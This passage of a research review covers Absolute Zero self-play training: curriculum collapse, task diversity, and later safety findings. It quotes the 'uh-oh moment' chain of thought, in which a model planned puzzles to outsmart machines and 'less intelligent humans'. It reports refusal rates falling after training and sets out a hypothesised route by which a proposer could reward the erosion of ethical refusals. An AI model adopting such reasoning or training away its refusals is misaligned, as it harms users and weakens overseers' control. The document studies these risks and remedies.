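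The most surprising result from Pu and colleagues was that, with the filter off, a grounded proposer paired with an ungrounded solver collapsed faster in Python than a pair with no access to the true answers. They think the grounded proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer. But in the small language, the same pair finished with a higher score, 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

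AZR has both a filter and grounded rewards, so it corresponds to the first row of the table, which has the best Python score of the seven. These results suggest that AZR is fairly safe from sudden collapse as long as its filter works well.

How well the filter has to work is less clear. Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of invalid tasks through, using ungrounded rewards for both roles. Admitting 5% of them barely changed test accuracy, from 0.674 to 0.668. Raising the share from 20% to 40% cut accuracy from 0.651 to 0.004, but a broader average that included other kinds of task hid the collapse, staying slightly above its starting level. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Accuracy ended at 0.481, compared with 0.686 with a strict filter throughout. Since admitting 5% from the start had barely lowered accuracy, some of that gap may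 be chance variation between runs.

More relevant to AZR, learning eventually stalled even with the filter on. The run with grounded rewards improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old tasks, and stalled at around step 440. In a filtered run with ungrounded rewards, more than 99% of late proposals were unusable, mostly because they no longer matched the solver's level. AZR's main runs used larger models and three task types, which may delay a stall, but at 500 steps they were too short to show that AZR avoids one. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, which would give up part of what makes Absolute Zero distinctive.

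### When the tasks become too similar

A loop can also fail when its tasks are all valid but keep exercising the same few skills. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in R-Zero, a 2025 system in which one copy of a model writes maths questions and another answers them. R-Zero has no interpreter and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It penalises questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch, but a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can require the same steps as one about cars and wheels. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to repeat earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to a peak of 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

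Repetition might not be the only cause, since R-Zero's majority answers could also become less reliable as questions get harder. But R-Diverse, which Li and colleagues built to fix the problem, also relies on majority answers, and its scores kept rising. It converts each question into a short program, penalises questions whose programs resemble earlier ones, and mixes old questions back into the solver's training.

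Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, took a different approach with a method called Prism. It divides mathematics into 128 regions and multiplies the reward for a question of suitable difficulty by

$$1+5e^{-n_c/\bar n}$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of questions in that region and $\bar n$ is the average count over all regions. A question in an untouched region earns six times the basic reward, one in an average region about 2.8 times, and one in a region with three times the average count only 1.25 times. Prism scored 3.98 points higher than R-Zero on AMC, a set of American competition problems. The regions come from about 12,500 existing problems in the MATH dataset, and Mishra accepts that the method is not strictly free of outside data.

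AZR has some protection against narrowing because it draws its example tasks at random from the whole history of a run. When Zhao and colleagues favoured recent tasks instead, they saw signs of collapse. They also tried, without success, a bonus for programs that differed from the examples. The bonus measured differences in the code's text, so, like R-Zero's penalty, it may have missed repeated skills.

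A proposer can also copy the examples it is shown. In a theorem-proving experiment, *CompassPlay* rewarded new theorems for teaching the solver in the same direction as a theorem shown in the prompt. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem shown, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

### Bringing human material back, or doing without it

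Some successors deal with narrowing by giving the proposer outside text. In SPICE, a 2025 system that Mishra describes, the model retrieves documents from a collection and writes questions based on them. The documents can supply facts and topics that the model would not have produced itself. People don't need to write the questions, but the method depends on a supply of documents. R-Few, another system in Mishra's survey, shows the proposer a small pool of human-labelled examples. According to Mishra, this delays the plateau but pulls the questions towards the topics people chose.

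R-Diverse provides the best evidence among these studies for doing without such material. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 42.6 to 52.6 over five rounds. Li and colleagues list 46.4 for Absolute Zero on the same base model, though Absolute Zero trains on code, while R-Diverse trains on mathematics questions like those in the tests. R-Diverse's questions also became harder. The untrained model answered 47.5% of the first round's questions correctly, but 39% of the fifth round's.

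Five rounds is a short run, however, with 25 training steps for the question writer and 75 for the solver. R-Diverse uses two additional pretrained models to compare questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 49.2 to 56.5, but the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 16.7 to 12.2. R-Diverse shows that self-made questions can stay useful for longer than R-Zero's did, but not that they can stay useful indefinitely.

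### Where people disagree

Zhao and colleagues hope that their approach will free reasoning models from "the constraints of human-curated data". They end their paper with "welcome to the era of experience", a phrase from a 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. According to Yu and colleagues, the essay calls for AI systems to learn less from fixed collections of human-labelled data and more from their own exploration. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing the same idea.

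Jack Morris takes a different view in his 2025 essay *There Are No New Ideas in AI... Only New Datasets*, arguing that progress comes from new sources of data. Zhao and colleagues cite the essay in support of their own conclusion, and the two positions are partly compatible. A Python interpreter can count as a new source of data because it produces correct answers that nobody has written down. But if Morris is right, self-play should help only while the model can still learn something new from its environment, and better ways of inventing tasks will not replace the search for richer environments.

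Other critics think too few subjects have answers a program can check. 刘 and 段 argue that synthetic data improves models' ability in fields such as mathematics and coding, where outside checks exist, but often amplifies noise elsewhere. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research and found it concentrated in fields where answers can be checked.

An AI judge could in principle replace the Python interpreter for essays or scientific hypotheses, but judges are easily misled. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 comparisons that tested whether length, formatting or a confident tone would sway them. Without written criteria, GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54% of the time, little better than guessing. With criteria it reached 75%, and the best model reached 84%. Yu and colleagues regard this as a problem that research can solve. Zhao and colleagues suggest formal mathematics, simulated worlds, the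 web and the physical world as future sources of feedback beyond Python.

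## What safety problems have been observed?

Zhao and colleagues reported the first warning sign themselves. At step 132 of training, the Llama-3.1-8B version of AZR generated a chain of thought that they call the "uh-oh moment". It described a plan to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be extremely hard to work out. The function was meant to confuse other AI models, including one called "Snippi", apparently an invented name. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

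The model was acting as proposer at the time, and its wording closely follows the prompt for deduction tasks. In that prompt, Zhao and colleagues ask for a program that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning to deduce the output from the input". They call the puzzle an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject", as they do in the induction prompt, and their criteria include difficulty and creativity. The model was therefore following their instructions to write something that would defeat whoever tried to solve it.

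On this reading, the passage is a weak model restating its instructions in showy language. Llama had the lowest scores of the six models in the study, and its other published chain of thought is muddled. While tracing a short program, it wrote that a variable containing "code" contained "codecandide", and it got a comparison wrong before reaching the right answer. A phrase from a model this weak is poor evidence that it has a settled aim.

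The prompt does not fully explain the passage, though. It mentions a test subject, but the model added the ranking of humans below machines. Training could also strengthen such language, because a high reward for a puzzle also makes the reasoning before it more likely. Yu and colleagues cite the passage as an example of unsafe reasoning that self-play might amplify over many rounds, but they did not measure whether this happens. The published example includes neither the finished puzzle nor its reward, so readers cannot tell whether training encouraged or discouraged this reasoning.

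This one selected example shows that AZR can produce such text without anyone asking for hostility to humans, but not how often this happens or whether training caused it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same prompts to the untrained Llama model and to versions from several points in training, then count how often each produces such text. Zhao and colleagues mention "several instances" from the Llama model but print only this one. They conclude that the method reduces the need for people to write tasks but "still necessitates oversight", and they list the safe management of self-improving systems as a problem they did not address.

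### Safety tests before and after training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) directly tested the safety of four of the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues had released, and of the models each was trained from, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. (This is not the group behind *Spurious Rewards*.) They used four benchmarks. Three consist of harmful requests (400 in HarmBench, 300 in HEx-PHI and about 21,300 in SALAD-Bench) and are scored by the percentage of responses that an AI judge rates safe. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, contains 160 requests for malicious software and is scored by the percentage that the model refuses. They used it only on the coder models.

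| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B (general) | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The strongest evidence comes from SALAD-Bench, which has so many requests that a drop of 6 to 9 points is far too large to be due to chance. The general 7B model's drop on HarmBench amounts to only 18 requests and, on its own, could be due to chance.

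The largest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder model refused 50 requests before training and one afterwards. The benchmark counts a response as a refusal only if the model clearly declines and writes no code. AZR spends its whole training writing and analysing programs, so it may have learned to answer every request with code. The refusal rate does not show whether that code would work as malware. On HEx-PHI, a judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for fully carrying out the harmful request, counts as unsafe. A model that became better at following instructions could therefore also score as less safe without becoming more willing to help with harm.

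Shao and colleagues also trained the two 7B models for 200 steps with the official AZR code, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate drifted downwards throughout. They describe the decline as gradual and cumulative, unlike that of a customer-service agent in the same study, whose behaviour deteriorated abruptly after it received a high rating for an unjustified refund.

That agent was one of several other systems in the study, and their failures are not evidence about Absolute Zero. Another was SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on a different kind of self-generated curriculum. Its rate of unsafe actions on phishing websites rose from 18% to 71%.

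### How much safety was there to lose?

The four starting models were base models, without the safety training that developers normally give a chat assistant. They already gave harmful answers to between 30% and 36% of HarmBench requests, and the coder models complied with about two-thirds of the requests for malware. Shao and colleagues describe the decline after AZR training as damage to the models' "inherent safety alignment", but the training weakened a fairly modest tendency to refuse, which the models had probably picked up from pretraining text.

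Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with models that already had safety training. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps, using Absolute Zero and another self-training method, EVOL-RL. Before this training, the models refused 96–99% of the 520 harmful requests in a benchmark called AdvBench. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and levelled off at about 70–75%. So the problem also affects models that initially refuse nearly all harmful requests. All three models were small, however, and refusal rates might fall less in larger ones. The decline was similar under EVOL-RL, which suggests that the cause is not specific to Absolute Zero.

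### Does ordinary RLVR do the same?

If RLVR on human-written problems reduces safety just as much, self-chosen tasks are not to blame. But *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety stayed the same or improved in RLVR models tested on about 1,400 harmful prompts from five collections, covering subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. The models included SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same starting point as AZR's general 7B model.

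Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For a given prompt, let g be the chance that a particular line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, and s the chance that it leads to a safe one. Their version of RLVR includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of each line of reasoning by a factor proportional to w = exp(g/β), and the change in safety satisfies

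$$|\Delta_{\text{safety}}|\le\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Both the covariance and the average use the original model's probabilities. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. If successful reasoning tends to be less safe, training makes such reasoning more common and safety falls.

This gives little reassurance about AZR, because the formula assumes a penalty that AZR lacks. The theory also treats each prompt separately, but training on Python puzzles changes weights that the model also uses when someone asks it for malware. The experimental results are more informative, although Cho and colleagues used different prompts and judges from Shao and colleagues. Running the same tests on SimpleRL-Zoo and AZR would give a much clearer answer, as would training AZR with the penalty.

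To find the cause, Shao and colleagues first examined the problems and solutions that the 7B coder model had generated during training. They found ordinary coding tasks with nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, below the 63.5% measured after self-play.

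The researchers suggest that the pressure to optimise for a task is the main cause of the drop in safety. Their experiment is preliminary, but it shows that training on harmless data can make a model less safe, even without reinforcement learning. They cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened models' refusals. The most likely explanation is that narrow training on code weakens any tendency to refuse that a model has, regardless of who chose the problems.

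### Tasks that nobody has reviewed

Nobody can review self-chosen tasks before training starts, which is a separate concern even if those tasks did not cause the measured decline. With ordinary RLVR, a developer can read the problems in advance. AZR prompts its model for 192 proposals at each step, or 96,000 over a full run, and the proposals depend on what the model has learned so far. People can read the logs afterwards, as Shao and colleagues did.

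During training, only automatic checks screen each proposal before the model learns from it. The forbidden-module filter is meant to protect the computer, but Zhao and colleagues still recommend running the programs on a separate, isolated service. The rewards cover correctness, difficulty and format. If the proposer began to favour programs with a harmful purpose, neither the filter nor the rewards would necessarily discourage it, as long as the programs ran properly and were suitably hard.

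A participant in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked what this means for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Common training methods depend on people controlling the tasks and being able to shape the rewards, but here the model generates its own tasks as it learns. The participant wondered whether existing proposals for supervising AI, such as having models debate each other, would still work, or whether the model would need separate constraints when it proposes tasks.

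One commenter disputed the premise in a reply, arguing that it matters whether a model learns from human data or from a reward signal, not whether it controls its own training. In this commenter's view, all current reinforcement learning makes models less aligned by default, including Absolute Zero. The commenter also expected little effect on plans for supervising AI systems from outside, since these mostly treat the model as a black box. Another participant found it very problematic to give an AI so much control over its training, and thought people would then be able to control only what it can sense and do in the physical world.

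A third commenter described how self-chosen tasks could lead to wider misbehaviour. The proposer might find tasks that are hard for the solver because it resists them on ethical grounds. Training would then reduce that resistance, and the change might spread to other behaviour. The scenario builds on emergent misalignment, a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated ways.

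AZR's reward formulas would allow this. Suppose the solver refuses a distasteful but otherwise easy task in six of eight attempts and answers correctly in the other two. The proposer earns 0.75, the same as for a task the solver fails six times because it is difficult. Training therefore rewards the proposer for finding more such tasks and the solver for complying. Nobody has reported seeing this in AZR. The harmless tasks that Shao and colleagues found are some evidence against it, but the model that produced them refused relatively little to begin with.

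### Attempts at a remedy

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the general 7B model after AZR training. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, on 1,000 pairs from an existing safety dataset. The HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. The gain was 13 requests out of 400, so chance could account for much of it. The repair also relied on outside data and human supervision, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge makes the system less autonomous.

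Yu and colleagues propose acting during training instead. They would reward sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers, and penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but only at steps that look unsafe. They also suggest recording where all training data came from and returning to an earlier version of the model if something goes wrong. They did not test these proposals.

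Liu and colleagues did build a safeguard into the training itself. They first break the model's internal activity into a large number of features and identify those that contribute most to refusals, using 1,429 harmful prompts from three datasets. These features, less than 2% of the total, form what they call the safety circuit. AZR's objective J then gains a penalty:

$$J_{\text{anchored}}(\theta)=J(\theta)-\kappa\,L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta)$$

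L_anchor measures how far the activity of the safety features has moved from its original pattern, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the model can change freely. Liu and colleagues report that this penalty preserved safety better than adding a reward for safe responses, used less compute, and caused little loss of capability. They also prove that if L_anchor stays below ε, the average chance of refusing a harmful request changes by at most C√ε, where C depends on the model and the size of the circuit. The guarantee is only useful if C is small.

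The method preserves refusals that a model already makes, so it suits models that have had safety training. It would help much less with the base models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which had few refusals to preserve.
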